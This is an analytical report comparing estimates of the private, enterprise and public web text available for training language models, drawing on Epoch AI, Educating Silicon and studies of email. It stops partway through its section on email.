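# How much private and enterprise text exists compared with the public web

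## What exactly is being compared?

Private text is text that is not open to the public, such as messages between friends or a ministry's files. Enterprise text is the private text that companies, governments and other organisations hold, including work email, chat, documents, wikis, tickets and code. Public web text is what anyone can read online without an account. Developers mainly use it to build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody has directly measured the amount of private text against the amount of public text, and published estimates of the ratio of private to public run from about two to more than a million. The range is this wide partly because the estimates count different things in different units.

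### Why the question arises

A language model learns to predict text, so what it knows comes largely from the writing its developers collected. A few developers publish a breakdown of that writing by source. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on an open model of that name, web pages make up 76.1% of a training mix of 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and academic PDFs another 13.6%. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) lists web shares of 79.8% and 92.6% for two other open models, SmolLM3 and Marin. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a much smaller share, 40%, but Reflection counts web pages about science, mathematics and programming separately.

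The big commercial developers disclose less, but European law now requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It adds that OpenAI did not design its crawler, the program that collects pages, to get past paywalls or passwords. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, also reports more than 10 trillion tokens, names Common Crawl as a source, and describes a crawler that respects paywalls and passwords.

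Both companies supplemented public text with private datasets from third parties and some of their users' conversations. OpenAI also worked with experienced professionals to create data representing real knowledge work, presumably because the web shows little of it. The summaries do not give the size of any of these additions, so the evidence for "mainly public" comes from the open models and from what the crawlers can reach.

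The size and content of closed text therefore affect how much recorded human knowledge the models have missed. They may have missed rather little if closed text is mostly scheduling and small talk, however many bytes it fills, but they have missed a lot if a good part of it explains how to make, run and repair things.

### The kinds of closed text

Closed text comes in several kinds, which differ in who holds them and in how much of each is prose:

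- Personal email and messages, in services such as Gmail and WhatsApp.
- Posts and comments on closed social platforms such as Facebook and Instagram, where a reader usually needs an account and often the writer's permission.
- Work email and workplace chat.
- Enterprise documents: reports, contracts, manuals, slides, minutes, and the drafts of all of these.
- Internal wikis, meaning web pages that staff write for one another.
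- Tickets, which record a fault or a request and what somebody did about it.
- Source code that its owner does not publish.
- Database records. Most fields hold names, dates, codes and amounts, though some hold free text, such as a nurse's note or an engineer's remark.

Estimates often use another pair of terms, the indexed web and the deep web, which divide the material differently. The indexed web is the set of pages that search engines list, and it is what people usually mean by public web text. The deep web is online content that search engines cannot reach, such as pages behind a login or pages that a site generates only in answer to a database query. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the research group Epoch AI's estimates, treats closed platforms such as Facebook as the largest component of the deep web.

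The deep web and private text overlap but are not the same. A newspaper archive behind a paywall is part of the deep web, even though the newspaper has published every article in it. A draft on an engineer's laptop is private but is not on the web at all. The ratio of deep web to indexed web is therefore not the ratio of private to public text, though the two are easy to confuse.

### Bytes, words and tokens

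Storage is measured in bytes, and one byte is enough for one letter of plain English. A terabyte is a trillion bytes, a petabyte is a thousand terabytes, an exabyte is a million terabytes, and a zettabyte is a billion terabytes. Words are closer to what a reader cares about, but they are hard to count in languages that don't put spaces between them, and program code has no clear equivalent of a word.

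People who build language models measure text in tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model reads, either a common short word or a fragment of a longer one. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, using a vocabulary built from the letter sequences that occur most often in a sample of text. Different makers use different vocabularies, so the same text can have different token counts. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) reports that "antidisestablishmentarianism" is five tokens for Google's Gemini and six for OpenAI's GPT-5.

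For large amounts of English, the usual rule is that a token is about 4 bytes of plain text, or 0.75 to 0.8 words. Villalobos and colleagues get 0.8 from a sample of web pages that averaged 5.5 bytes per word, including the space, and 4.4 bytes per token. They round to 4 bytes per token for their estimates, with a range of 2 to 5. Text stocks are large enough to count in trillions of tokens (T). At 4 bytes per token, 1,000T, or one quadrillion tokens, takes up about 4 petabytes.

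The rule is only approximate. Roberts and colleagues ran ten tokenizers over eight kinds of material and found that, on ordinary text, the highest and lowest numbers of characters per token differed by roughly 20 to 50%. Essays had about 25% more characters per token than technical papers. Newer tokenizers fit more plain English into each token. The one in *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) reaches 4.9 bytes per token on plain English, but only 3.4 on code.

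The rule of 4 bytes per token probably undercounts somewhat the tokens in private text such as email and code. With the older GPT-2 tokenizer, Villalobos and colleagues found 4.15 characters per token in books, 3.44 in the emails of the energy company Enron, which became public after its collapse, and 2.53 in code from the hosting site GitHub. At those rates, a terabyte of work email would contain about 290 billion tokens and a terabyte of code nearly 400 billion, compared with 250 billion under the 4-byte rule. These differences are small compared with a dispute over factors of a thousand.

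Converting in the wrong direction causes a larger error. Tokens are shorter than words, so a text always has more tokens than words, and dividing the word count by 0.8 gives the token count. In one place, Villalobos and colleagues multiply by 0.8 instead, turning an average WhatsApp message of 5.66 words into about 4.5 tokens when the answer is about 7. This makes their figure for the text in messaging apps more than a third too low.

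### A terabyte of text and a terabyte of video

Many of the largest figures for the world's data, such as the yearly zettabyte totals from the market-research firm IDC, count data in every medium, not just text. Filling one terabyte in different ways shows what happens when someone reads such a total as text.

A trillion bytes of plain text is 250 billion tokens at 4 bytes a token, or 190 to 200 billion words at 0.75 to 0.8 words a token.

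Estimating how many words a terabyte of video holds requires a rate of bytes per hour. Hilbert (2015), in *A review of large-scale 'How much information?' inventories*, cites a study that found Americans watched, heard and read 3.6 zettabytes in 1.3 trillion hours outside work in 2008, or about 2.8 gigabytes (billion bytes) an hour. This is an average over all media, but video supplied most of the bytes, so it is a usable approximation for video. At that rate, a terabyte lasts about 360 hours. People speak at 100 to 160 words a minute, or 6,000 to 9,600 an hour, so if somebody talks the whole time, the terabyte holds 2 to 3.5 million words.

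Lightly compressed studio footage can take 300 gigabytes an hour, and then the same terabyte holds a little over three hours of speech.

| One terabyte of | Hours of speech | Words | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English text | none | 190–200 billion | 250 billion |
| Video at 2.8 GB an hour | about 360 | 2–3.5 million | 3–5 million |
| Video at 300 GB an hour | about 3 | 20,000–32,000 | 25,000–43,000 |
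| Silent security footage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A terabyte of text thus holds at least 50,000 times as many words as a terabyte of video, and several million times as many as a terabyte of the studio footage. But a film carries more than its dialogue, and Japan's Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications took this into account in its surveys of information flow, which Hilbert describes. It converted all media into words, counting 120 for a minute of speech by radio or telephone, 80 for a picture on a faxed page, and 1,320 for a minute of television. Even at that rate, 360 hours of television come to about 29 million words, and a terabyte of text holds several thousand times as many.

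File size also overstates the amount of text in files that do contain text, though by less. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that a downloaded web page is 10 to 20 times larger than its plain text, because the file also contains layout code and scripts. A terabyte of downloaded pages therefore contains only 50 to 100 gigabytes of text, or roughly 12 to 25 billion tokens. Companies' many slide decks and scanned contracts probably contain even less text per terabyte, since the files store a picture of each page.

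### What is in storage and what only passes through

A stock is the amount of text stored at a given moment, and a flow is the amount people produce or send in a period, whether or not anyone keeps it. The web is usually measured as a stock and email as a flow, so the two figures cannot be compared directly. Converting a flow into a stock requires assumptions about how many years of text to count and how much of it was deleted. For Twitter, Villalobos and colleagues start from about 1.5T tokens a year, assume that the number of users stayed constant for twelve years, and estimate a stock of around 17T tokens. They do not account for deleted posts.

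Storage capacity also differs from the amount of data stored. A company that buys a petabyte of disks has not necessarily written a petabyte of data. The gap between capacity and use can be very large, at least for networks. Hilbert calculates that if every internet subscription in 2007 had run at its promised speed day and night, the network would have had to carry 13.6 zettabytes. Traffic on the backbone, the main long-distance links, was about 68 exabytes, or 1/200 of that amount.

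Not all data is kept after it is created. A video call, a sensor reading or a web page on its way to a phone may exist for only a second. Hilbert gives an example of two similar figures that measure different things. IDC's researchers put the "digital universe" of 2007 at 281 exabytes, while Hilbert and Priscila López put the world's capacity to store information at 295 exabytes. IDC counted creation and transmission as well as storage, and counted raw bits, whereas Hilbert and López counted only storage and assumed the best available compression.

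### Originals and copies

An email to twenty colleagues sits in twenty mailboxes, and each reply may quote it again. Contracts start from templates, a report goes through a dozen saved versions, and the backup system copies all of it every night. How much this copying inflates the total depends on the archive, but its effect on the public web is well documented in one case. Reflection AI began with 245 billion web pages from Common Crawl and commercial suppliers. Removing exact duplicates of the extracted text left 97 billion pages, so three in five were exact copies. Deduplication usually also includes a step that removes near-copies. At Reflection, this step removed another 53% of the tokens, not counting non-English pages, which the company processed separately.

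Whether copies belong in the count depends on the purpose. A disk seller should count them, but someone asking what the models have missed should not, because another copy of a memo adds no new information. Hilbert compares two inventories for the year 2000 that show how much this choice and the previous ones can change the total: about 4 exabytes of unique information produced worldwide, and about 1,200 exabytes of capacity to store and communicate information. Both figures may be correct, even though the second is about 300 times the first.

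### How much exists, how much is usable, how much is technical

Even after everyone agrees on units, stocks and copies, "how much private text is there?" can mean three things: how much exists, how much a developer could use for training, or how much contains technical knowledge, meaning knowledge of how to design, make, run or repair something. How much is usable for training depends on quality and, for private text, also on consent, law and access. Hilbert defends the plain count as a necessary start, because one cannot discuss value per unit of information without first counting the units. That seems right, but the count alone does not measure value.

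The three answers differ on the public web. Reflection AI had 111T tokens left after removing exact copies, again excluding non-English pages. Removing near-copies reduced this to 52.7T, rule-based filters to 19.5T, and classifiers (small models that score each page for quality) to 9.7T. About 3.1T of that was mathematics, code or other science and engineering text. This category is broader than know-how, since it also includes school physics lessons, but it is the closest thing to a measurement of it.

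For the same set of pages, the existing stock was eleven times the usable stock and thirty-six times the usable technical stock. Technical text made up about 9% of the 111T existing stock but 31% of the 9.7T usable stock, because the filters kept a much smaller share of general pages than of technical ones. Applying the 31% to the 111T would give about 35T of technical text, but Reflection classified only 10T as technical.

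## How much text is on the public web?

Only a search company can count the pages in its own index, so everyone else has to estimate. Villalobos and colleagues did this for Google in 2024. They arrived at 510T tokens of text on the indexed web, with a 95% interval of 130T to 2,100T. The calculation is short:

tokens = pages in the index × bytes of plain text per page ÷ bytes per token

The number of pages is by far the least certain of these inputs.

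### Counting the pages

The page count uses a method that van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder published in 2016. It estimates the size of a search engine's index from the number of results the engine reports for a single word. Suppose a word occurs in one of every thousand documents in a large sample of web text, and Google reports 250 million results for it. If the word is equally common in Google's index, the index holds about 250 billion pages.

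An estimate from a single word is noisy, so Villalobos and colleagues averaged the estimates from 100 "pivot words", evenly spaced from common to rare on a logarithmic scale. They took the word frequencies from RefinedWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages. The 100 estimates had a median of 250 billion pages and a mean of 330 billion, with a 95% interval of 100 to 1,200 billion. Using word frequencies from different years between 2013 and 2021 changed the result by less than 10%.

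### From pages to tokens

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text per page from Common Crawl, assuming that its pages are typical of the indexed web. The average page there had about 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021. They used 7,000 bytes, or roughly 1,300 English words. At 4 bytes per token, that is 1,750 tokens per page, or about 440T tokens across 250 billion pages.

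The published median is 510T, about a sixth higher. Villalobos and colleagues don't explain the gap, but it probably comes from how they combined the inputs. They described each input as a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) and drew random values from these distributions many times. The median of a product of log-normal quantities equals the product of their medians, so medians of 250 billion pages, 7,000 bytes per page and 4 bytes per token would have produced 440T.

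So at least one curve probably had a different midpoint. The published range for pages, 100 to 1,200 billion, has a logarithmic midpoint near 350 billion, and the range for bytes per token, 2 to 5, has one near 3.2. A curve fitted to either range would raise the median, since more pages or fewer bytes per token means more tokens. The full formula also includes growth of 0 to 10% a year, and three years at 5% would alone raise 440T to just over 500T. Any of these could explain the difference, which is small compared with an interval whose top is sixteen times its bottom.

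### Common Crawl and the whole web

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl contains 130T tokens, with an interval of 100T to 260T. That is 75 billion pages, their count of the distinct addresses in the archive, at 1,750 tokens each. They also describe Common Crawl as having over 250 billion pages, presumably because its crawler has visited many addresses more than once. The 250 billion figure matches the estimate for Google's index by coincidence.

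Their estimate for the whole web is 3,100T tokens, with an interval of 1,900T to 5,200T. They based it on the number of internet users instead of the number of pages. They used large platforms' user statistics to estimate that people uploaded 180T to 500T tokens in 2024. They then assumed that the average internet user had always written at the same rate, scaled the 2024 amount by the number of users in each earlier year, and added up the years. The total is about ten times a mid-range figure for 2024.

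Villalobos and colleagues call this an upper bound on the indexed web, since it also covers closed platforms, but the bound is loose. They don't itemise the 180T, but the yearly flows they list for individual platforms add up to about 177T, of which 165T is instant messages. If the lower figure comes from these flows, "the whole web" is mostly private conversation, and a ratio of private text to the whole web would count private text in both the numerator and the denominator.

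Any ratio of private to public text depends heavily on which of these figures is used. The whole-web estimate is 24 times the Common Crawl estimate in the same table.

### Testing the page count

Google's index doesn't seem to grow. Van den Bosch and his co-authors tracked its size from 2006 to 2015 and found large swings around a stable average. Yet over roughly the same period, the number of internet users rose, Wikipedia added pages, and internet traffic grew, by 24% in 2016 alone.

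Villalobos and colleagues suggest several explanations. The loss of old pages could cancel out much of the growth, since most studies find that between 2% and 16% of links break each year. Google may also keep its index at a chosen size and drop the least useful pages as it finds better ones. Finally, both Google and Common Crawl may underrepresent the non-Western countries where most new internet users live.

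These explanations affect the estimate differently. If pages vanish as fast as people write them, the index still fairly represents what is online. If Google caps the index, 250 billion is only the number of pages Google considers worth keeping, and the public web could be much larger. Google acknowledged in a 2008 blog post that it doesn't index every page it crawls. The omitted pages matter for a count of public text, but they may not matter much for training language models, since Villalobos and colleagues expect quality filters to remove most of what search engines reject.

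The result counts are another weak point. Villalobos and colleagues obtained theirs through a Google interface for programmers, which gives counts about twice as high as the ordinary search page for the same words, and their method provides no way to tell which is right. They say this difference is the main reason their estimate of 250 billion pages is so much higher than the 2016 estimate, which was in the tens of billions. But halving their estimate still leaves 125 billion pages, so the difference in counts explains only part of the gap.

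The English share of the web is also uncertain. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, but one industry report puts English at 58.8% of the web, while the Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet puts it at around 20%. For a given number of English pages, the total would be 2.25 times as large if the English share were 20% rather than 45%.

Villalobos and colleagues also cite a 2024 article by C. Shepard whose title gives the size of Google's index as 400 billion documents. That is 60% above their own median estimate and well inside their interval.

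| Version of the calculation | Text on the indexed web |
|---|---|
| Published median | 510T |
| Central inputs multiplied directly | 440T |
| Published median, with result counts halved as on Google's search page | 255T |
| 400 billion documents of average length | 700T |
| Published median, with English at 20% of the web instead of 45% | 1,150T |

All of these fall within the published interval, so the interval seems to represent the uncertainty fairly. 500T is a reasonable estimate to use, though the true amount could easily be half or double that.

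A larger web index in 2026 would not necessarily mean more human writing, because the pivot-word method counts every page in the index, including any written by AI. OpenAI was reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Most of this presumably went to individual users, but anyone can paste a chatbot's answer into a web page.

### What is left after filtering

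A developer wouldn't want to train on all 510T, because much of it is spam, menus, boilerplate and near-copies. Villalobos and colleagues estimate, with 95% confidence, that developers can train on between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of model performance.

They base this range on two experiments with quite different results. RefinedWeb, a 5T-token dataset, outperformed curated collections even though its filters removed only about 30% of the text. Marion et al. (2023) started with Common Crawl text that ordinary filters had already cut to a fifth of its original size, and got their best results by discarding half of that, which left 10% of the original. The RefinedWeb result would support keeping more than 40%, so the range is a judgement informed by experiments rather than a measurement.

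Villalobos and colleagues then raise their estimate to account for repetition, since developers can train on good text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and their co-authors (2025) tested the effect of repeating data in about 400 training runs. With a fixed computing budget, up to four passes over the same data gave almost the same loss (the model's error in predicting text) as an equal amount of new data. With more passes, the benefit of extra computing eventually fell to zero.

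Villalobos and colleagues took their estimate of the maximum gain, 3 to 15 times the size of the dataset, from an earlier version of that work. They lowered the top of the range to 5 because reaching 15 would take far more passes over the data than developers normally make. Epoch AI's summary of the paper gives the credit for repeated passes as a factor of 2 to 5.

Epoch calls the result the effective stock and estimates it at about 300T, with a 90% interval of 100T to 1,000T. The midpoints of the ranges on a logarithmic scale give roughly the same figure. Keeping 20% of 510T leaves about 100T, and multiplying that by a little over three for repetition gives just over 300T.

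The effective stock of 300T therefore contains only about 100T of distinct text. The other 200T comes from counting repeated readings of the same pages. The 300T figure is not directly comparable with a raw count of all the world's emails, because it has been filtered and then increased to account for rereading.

It is also unclear whether the 510T already excludes copies. The 2024 paper calls it the raw stock, but in a follow-up the same year Epoch AI describes about 500T as the size of the indexed web "after deduplication". "Raw" seems more accurate, because the method counts pages in Google's index without removing copies. Google presumably leaves out many exact duplicates itself, but near-copies probably remain. If removing them cut the total by 53%, as it did at Reflection AI, the distinct usable text would fall from about 100T to about 50T, and the effective stock would fall to about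 150T, still within Epoch's interval.

### What developers have extracted

Existing datasets offer a check that doesn't depend on Google. The blog Educating Silicon published an independent inventory of the world's text in 2024, based partly on such datasets. It estimates that raw Common Crawl contains "at least 100 trillion tokens", and doesn't give a more precise figure because so much of the text is junk and repetition. This agrees with the low end of Epoch's range for Common Crawl.

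FineWeb is a 15T-token English dataset filtered from Common Crawl's snapshots since 2013. According to Epoch AI, its makers discarded about 85% of the original tokens, which implies a starting pool of around 100T.

The 15T includes many copies. Educating Silicon explains that the FineWeb team left them in because models trained on a fully deduplicated version performed worse. In effect, popular text appears in the training data several times and obscure text once. Full deduplication would shrink FineWeb by about 75%, to 3T or 4T, and only this smaller number measures how much distinct text it contains. The same caution applies to other advertised sizes, such as 30T tokens for the open dataset RedPajama-V2.

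Reflection AI had 111T tokens of English text after removing exact copies, which allows a closer test of Epoch's estimate, though not all of the text came from Common Crawl. If English makes up 45% of the web, Epoch's 510T includes about 230T of English, and Reflection had collected roughly half that amount. Scaling the 111T up to all languages gives almost 250T, so the bottom of Epoch's interval, 130T, looks too low for a count that includes near-copies. But removing near-copies as well lowers the scaled-up figure to about 117T.

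The same test applies to the quality cut. Epoch estimates that the English part of Common Crawl is about 59T, so keeping 10 to 40% of it would leave 6T to 23T. Reflection ended up with 9.7T, which is within that range, while the deduplicated FineWeb is below it at 3T to 4T. A gap of two or three times is not very surprising, because the two teams used different filters and started from different collections. Neither result suggests that Epoch's range is too low.

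Educating Silicon guesses that the whole web contains 60T to 160T tokens of high-quality text in all languages. Epoch's rule of 10 to 40% gives 51T to 204T. The agreement is encouraging but is weak evidence, because Educating Silicon calls the reasoning behind its guess "extremely crude".

### Public text outside ordinary web pages

Common Crawl mostly collects ordinary web pages. It misses PDFs, sites that assemble their pages in the reader's browser, and anything behind a login. Some of the missing material is public and unusually good, so it is worth asking how much it would add. Educating Silicon gives rough sizes for several kinds:

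| Material | Tokens | How the author got there |
|---|---|---|
| Public source code | 0.78T | size of The Stack v2, a dataset of most public code |
| Academic articles | 1T | 180 million articles of about 4,500 words, three-quarters of them in English |
| Patents | 0.2T | about 21 million grants and applications |
| US federal court documents | 2.7T | over a billion documents of about nine pages |
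| Speech on YouTube | 7T | a quarter of 14.7 billion public videos, transcribed |
| Speech on TikTok | 4.9T | 18% of about 250 billion short videos, transcribed |
| Podcasts | 0.75T | 100 million episodes of 40 minutes |

Not all of this is strictly public. Many journals charge for their articles, and the American court system charges 10 cents a page, so a full copy of its documents would cost around a billion dollars.

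Together these come to about 17T, which is 3% of Epoch's 510T and smaller than that estimate's margin of error. But 17T is a noticeable addition to the roughly 100T of distinct usable web text, and the articles, patents and code are much denser in technical knowledge than the average web page. Developers already use some of this text. Olmo 3's training mix includes about 0.8T tokens of academic PDFs, which is close to the blog's figure for all academic articles.

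Books are the other obvious source of good text, although most are not on the public web. The blog estimates that all distinct books in existence contain about 21T tokens, assuming 180 million titles of 90,000 words each. That would be about 4% of the amount of text on the indexed web.

### The forecast that public text would run out

Epoch AI made its estimate to forecast when developers would run out of public text. In 2024 it gave an 80% chance that they would fully use the effective stock between 2026 and 2032. The stock counts as fully used in the year when a single training run would need as much data as the whole effective stock provides.

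Villalobos and colleagues made two projections of demand for training data and gave them equal weight. One continued the historical trend. Across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the largest in 2024 contained about 10 to 15 trillion tokens.

The other projection started from computing power. Training a model takes about 6 operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token. An earlier study had found that a given amount of computing yields the best model when there are about 20 tokens per parameter. Together these give the dataset size D for a computing budget of C operations:

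D = √(20C ÷ 6)

They expected a developer to reach a budget of 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 2028. That budget requires about 400T tokens, roughly the effective stock in that year. Their median estimate for when the stock would be fully used was also 2028.

The date of full use depends heavily on how developers train their models. A smaller model trained on more data costs less to run, so many developers go past the standard 20 tokens per parameter, which is called overtraining. Meta trained Llama 3 70B at about ten times the standard ratio. For a given computing budget, the data required grows with the square root of the ratio, so five times the ratio requires only 2.2 times the data, and a hundred times the ratio requires ten times the data. Epoch AI calculated that full use would come in 2027 if developers overtrained by a factor of five, and in 2025 if by a factor of a hundred.

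Epoch had already moved this date once. In 2022 its researchers predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, because they counted only about 10T tokens of it, half from curated sources such as books and papers. Later experiments showed that well-filtered web pages could outperform curated text, so the researchers made their estimate of the stock five times larger. Allowing for repeated training on the same text then multiplied the estimate by another two to five. The amount of text online hardly changed in those two years, but the researchers now considered more of it good enough to count. A filter that made more web text usable could move the date again.

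### Training sets since 2024

Epoch keeps a table of training-set sizes for notable models. Epoch AI lists the following for some of the larger language models up to August 2025:

| Model | Released | Training set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | April 2024 | 15T |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 18T |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 15T |
| Llama 4 (Meta), including images | April 2025 | 30T |
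| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36T |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 16T |
| GLM 4.5 (Zhipu AI) | August 2025 | 23T |

Qwen3 is exactly on the 2024 trend, since multiplying 15T by 2.4 for one year of growth gives 36T. Most of the other models are below the trend.

The table also lists 150T for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only 23T for a smaller model in the same family released on the same day. The larger number is unexplained. According to Our World in Data (2026), which republishes Epoch's data, the sizes count each piece of training data once, however many times the model trains on it. By that definition, 150T would be more than Epoch's central estimate of all distinct usable text. The number may have been calculated from the computing used, or may include text that other models generated, and it isn't good evidence about the supply of human writing.

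Comparisons with older entries also need care because part of the table seems to be in words rather than tokens. Villalobos and colleagues give 12T tokens for DBRX, a 2024 model, but the table lists 9T, which is exactly the number of words in 12T tokens at 0.75 words per token. Mixing the units makes growth look slightly faster than it was.

Less information is available for 2026. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 give only a minimum of 10T tokens. Among small models, a typical training set still seems to be about the same size as in 2024. *The Metis-1.6 Technical Report* (2026), by a single researcher, compares two models trained on 1.02T tokens each with other small models. It gives 1.02T as roughly a twelfth of the median among the models that disclose their data, so the median is about 12T.

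If the largest training set in the spring of 2025 really was 36T, it was about an eighth of the effective stock. Growing at 2.4 times a year, training sets would reach 300T in the autumn of 2027. Epoch AI's page of dataset trends gives a faster rate for language models, 3.7 times a year, at which they would reach 300T around the end of 2026. The forecast could therefore still prove right or wrong, and we can't tell which from disclosed sizes while the leading developers publish only minimums.

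Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) again estimates the stock of human-written public text at between 100T and 1,000T, and says developers could plausibly exhaust it before 2027. As in 2024, the researchers expect AI to keep advancing anyway. Their reason in 2025 is that developers can also train on images, video and model-generated text. Training for step-by-step reasoning needs particularly little human text. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used tens of millions of human-written tokens to train R1 this way, and that the model generated trillions more during the process.

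The publications from April to November 2026 on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page cover chips, data centres, spending and robots. None is a new estimate of the text stock, so the 2024 figures still appear to be current.

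## How much text is in private email and messages?

Only the companies that run mail servers and messaging apps could count the text in them, and they publish little more than occasional round numbers for daily traffic. Everyone else has to estimate the total by multiplying those numbers by guesses about length, repetition and storage. Villalobos and colleagues, in an appendix to their 2024 paper, and Educating Silicon, in its inventory the same year, both estimated that email and chat together hold more text than the indexed web, which has about 500T tokens.

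### Two estimates of email

Villalobos and colleagues start from 300 billion emails a day, which they round to 100 trillion a year. They assume that 10% of these are unique, since most email is advertising, newsletters and other mass mail. They also assume that a unique email has about 50 words, which gives a total of 500 trillion words, or 625T tokens at 0.8 words per token.

The blog Educating Silicon starts from 350 billion emails a day. It cites a spam share of 50% to 85%, uses the top of that range, and gets 45 billion real emails. It then removes three-quarters of those, on the assumption that the total counts an email once for each recipient. That leaves 11 billion a day, about 3% of the starting number. At 50 words each, they contain roughly half a trillion words. The blog guesses that the average user has five years of email, which makes 900 trillion words, or 1,200T tokens.

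| | Villalobos and colleagues | Educating Silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Emails a day | 300 billion | 350 billion |
| Share that is unique | 10% | about 3% |
| Words per email | 50 | 50 |
| Words per token | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Years counted | 1 | 5 |
| Published total | 625T | 1,200T |
| Text per year | 625T | 240T |
| Text over five years | 3,100T | 1,200T |

The 625T is the text from one year, but Villalobos and colleagues compare it with their stock of deep-web text, which covers ten years or more of posts. Over the five years that the blog uses, their inputs give about 3,100T, which matches their estimate for the whole web only by coincidence. Their published email estimate is half as large as the blog's, but over the same period it would be 2.6 times as large, mainly because their unique share is 10% and the blog's is 3%.

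The blog's own total is also sensitive to the spam share. Removing 85% of 350 billion emails leaves 52.5 billion, not 45 billion, which gives a total of 1,600T if the intermediate steps aren't rounded. With spam at 50%, the bottom of the range the blog cites, the same steps give 5,300T.

### Where the daily count comes from

The 300 billion figure comes from the Radicati Group's *Email Statistics Report, 2020-2024* (2020), a market-research report that puts daily traffic in 2020 at 306.4 billion emails. Educating Silicon is "a little dubious" about its own figure of 350 billion. The most official-looking source it found was a small consultancy's report that gave no methodology. That report was probably also from Radicati, whose figure for 2023 is 347.3 billion.

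Successive editions show how little measurement is behind these numbers. The Radicati Group's *Email Statistics Report, 2018-2022* (2018) forecast 306.4 billion emails a day for 2020, and the 2020 edition gave the same figure for that year. The 2020 edition forecast 361.6 billion for 2024, and the *Email Statistics Report, 2024-2028* (2024) gives the same figure for that year. Its number of email users, 4,481 million, also matches the earlier forecast to the nearest million. New counts would be very unlikely to match old forecasts this closely, especially after the pandemic moved so much office work online. The series looks like a growth curve of about 4% a year that Radicati drew in advance and has not revised.

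Radicati says it combines surveys, a database of users and accounts, and market-share and sales information from vendors, and it calls its methods "proprietary and confidential". None of the inputs it lists is a count of messages. Radicati also doesn't explain in its summaries whether the total includes spam, or whether an email to twenty people counts once or twenty times.

Other publications repeat Radicati's forecasts. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, quoted its prediction of 319.6 billion emails a day for 2021 as evidence that email was not dying. UniOne's *How Many Emails Are Sent Per Day in 2026?* gives 392.5 billion, the 2026 forecast in Radicati's 2024 edition. The forecast for 2025 is 376.4 billion. These are the newest figures available, and they would raise the starting number by about 31% in the estimate by Villalobos and colleagues and about 12% in the blog's.

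Radicati's total, which implies about 81 emails per user per day in 2024, is at least the right order of magnitude. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) covers 16 billion emails sent and received by 2 million Yahoo Mail users over "several months", or 8,000 per user. That is 44 a day if the period was six months and 89 a day if it was three. These users were more active than most, since each had exchanged at least five replies in each direction with another user. But the collection left out both social network notifications and personal mail to and from other providers.

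### How much email is original

Two studies of Yahoo Mail provide a check on the 10% unique share that Villalobos and colleagues use. In *How Many Folders Do You Really Need?*, Grbovic, Halawi and colleagues (2016) estimated that machines generated 90% of the more than 500 billion non-spam messages that consenting users received over six months. That leaves at most 10% written by people.

The more recent figure, from *Classifying Emails into Human vs Machine Category* (Kang, Shang and Langlois, 2021), is lower. In a random sample of Yahoo's mail, 5.1% of emails were labeled human, 67% machine-generated and 28% unclear. An email counted as human if an individual wrote it, and as machine-generated if it was automatic, mass marketing or based on a template. If the unclear emails divide in the same proportion as the rest, people wrote about 7% of the total.

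Even 7% is a little too high for the share of unique text, because a personal email to a family of six arrives six times. The evidence therefore suggests that the share for consumer mail is around 5%, between the two estimates. Work email may well be different, since people presumably write a larger share of it. Grbovic and colleagues excluded it from their study because its traffic is "drastically different in size and nature".

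Dividing each estimate by the number of email users gives another rough test. If 10% of 300 billion daily emails are original, each of Radicati's 4.5 billion users writes nearly seven a day. The blog's 11 billion works out to two or three each, and 5% of the 2024 total works out to four. Four seems high for an average that includes people who have an address only to sign up for other services, but office workers could raise it a lot.

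### How long an email is

Both estimates use 50 words per email, so comparing them can't reveal an error in that figure. Villalobos and colleagues cite a study of email conversations for it, and Educating Silicon relies on its author's inbox and public collections such as the Enron emails.

Fifty words is close to the length of a typical email, but estimating the total amount of text requires the mean. Kooti and colleagues measured the replies that pairs of Yahoo users sent each other, excluding quoted text. The median reply had 43 words and the most common length was five words, but the mean was 153 because 30% of replies had more than 100 words and some were far longer. Using 153 words instead of 50 would triple both estimates.

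The mean of 153 could be too high. Kooti and colleagues could not detect quotations when people replied between the lines of the original message, so some copied text remains, along with anything people pasted in. They also studied only replies between pairs of regular correspondents, and first messages may be longer or shorter.

The Enron emails don't support a mean of 50 words either. In a sample of 1,010, Villalobos and colleagues found an average of 1,618 characters, or nearly 300 words (470 tokens). Their estimate for the world's email uses about 63 tokens per email. Part of the gap is probably quoted and forwarded text, which a count of original writing should leave out.

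### How long people keep email

The blog's estimate assumes five years of storage, which is a guess, and neither source cites a measurement. Some people have kept everything since Gmail launched twenty years ago, while others empty their mailboxes or have employers who delete old mail on a schedule. The blog estimates that Gmail alone holds around 400T tokens, a third of the estimated total.

People seem to keep personal email longer than other email. In the sample Kang and colleagues describe, 1.7% of the messages that users deleted unopened came from people, compared with 27% of those they opened and kept. So stored mail contains a larger share of human writing than incoming mail, and a deletion rate for all email would overstate how much personal writing people delete.

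### Which input matters most

The formula for email is a product:

tokens = emails a day × 365 × years kept × unique share × mean words ÷ words per token

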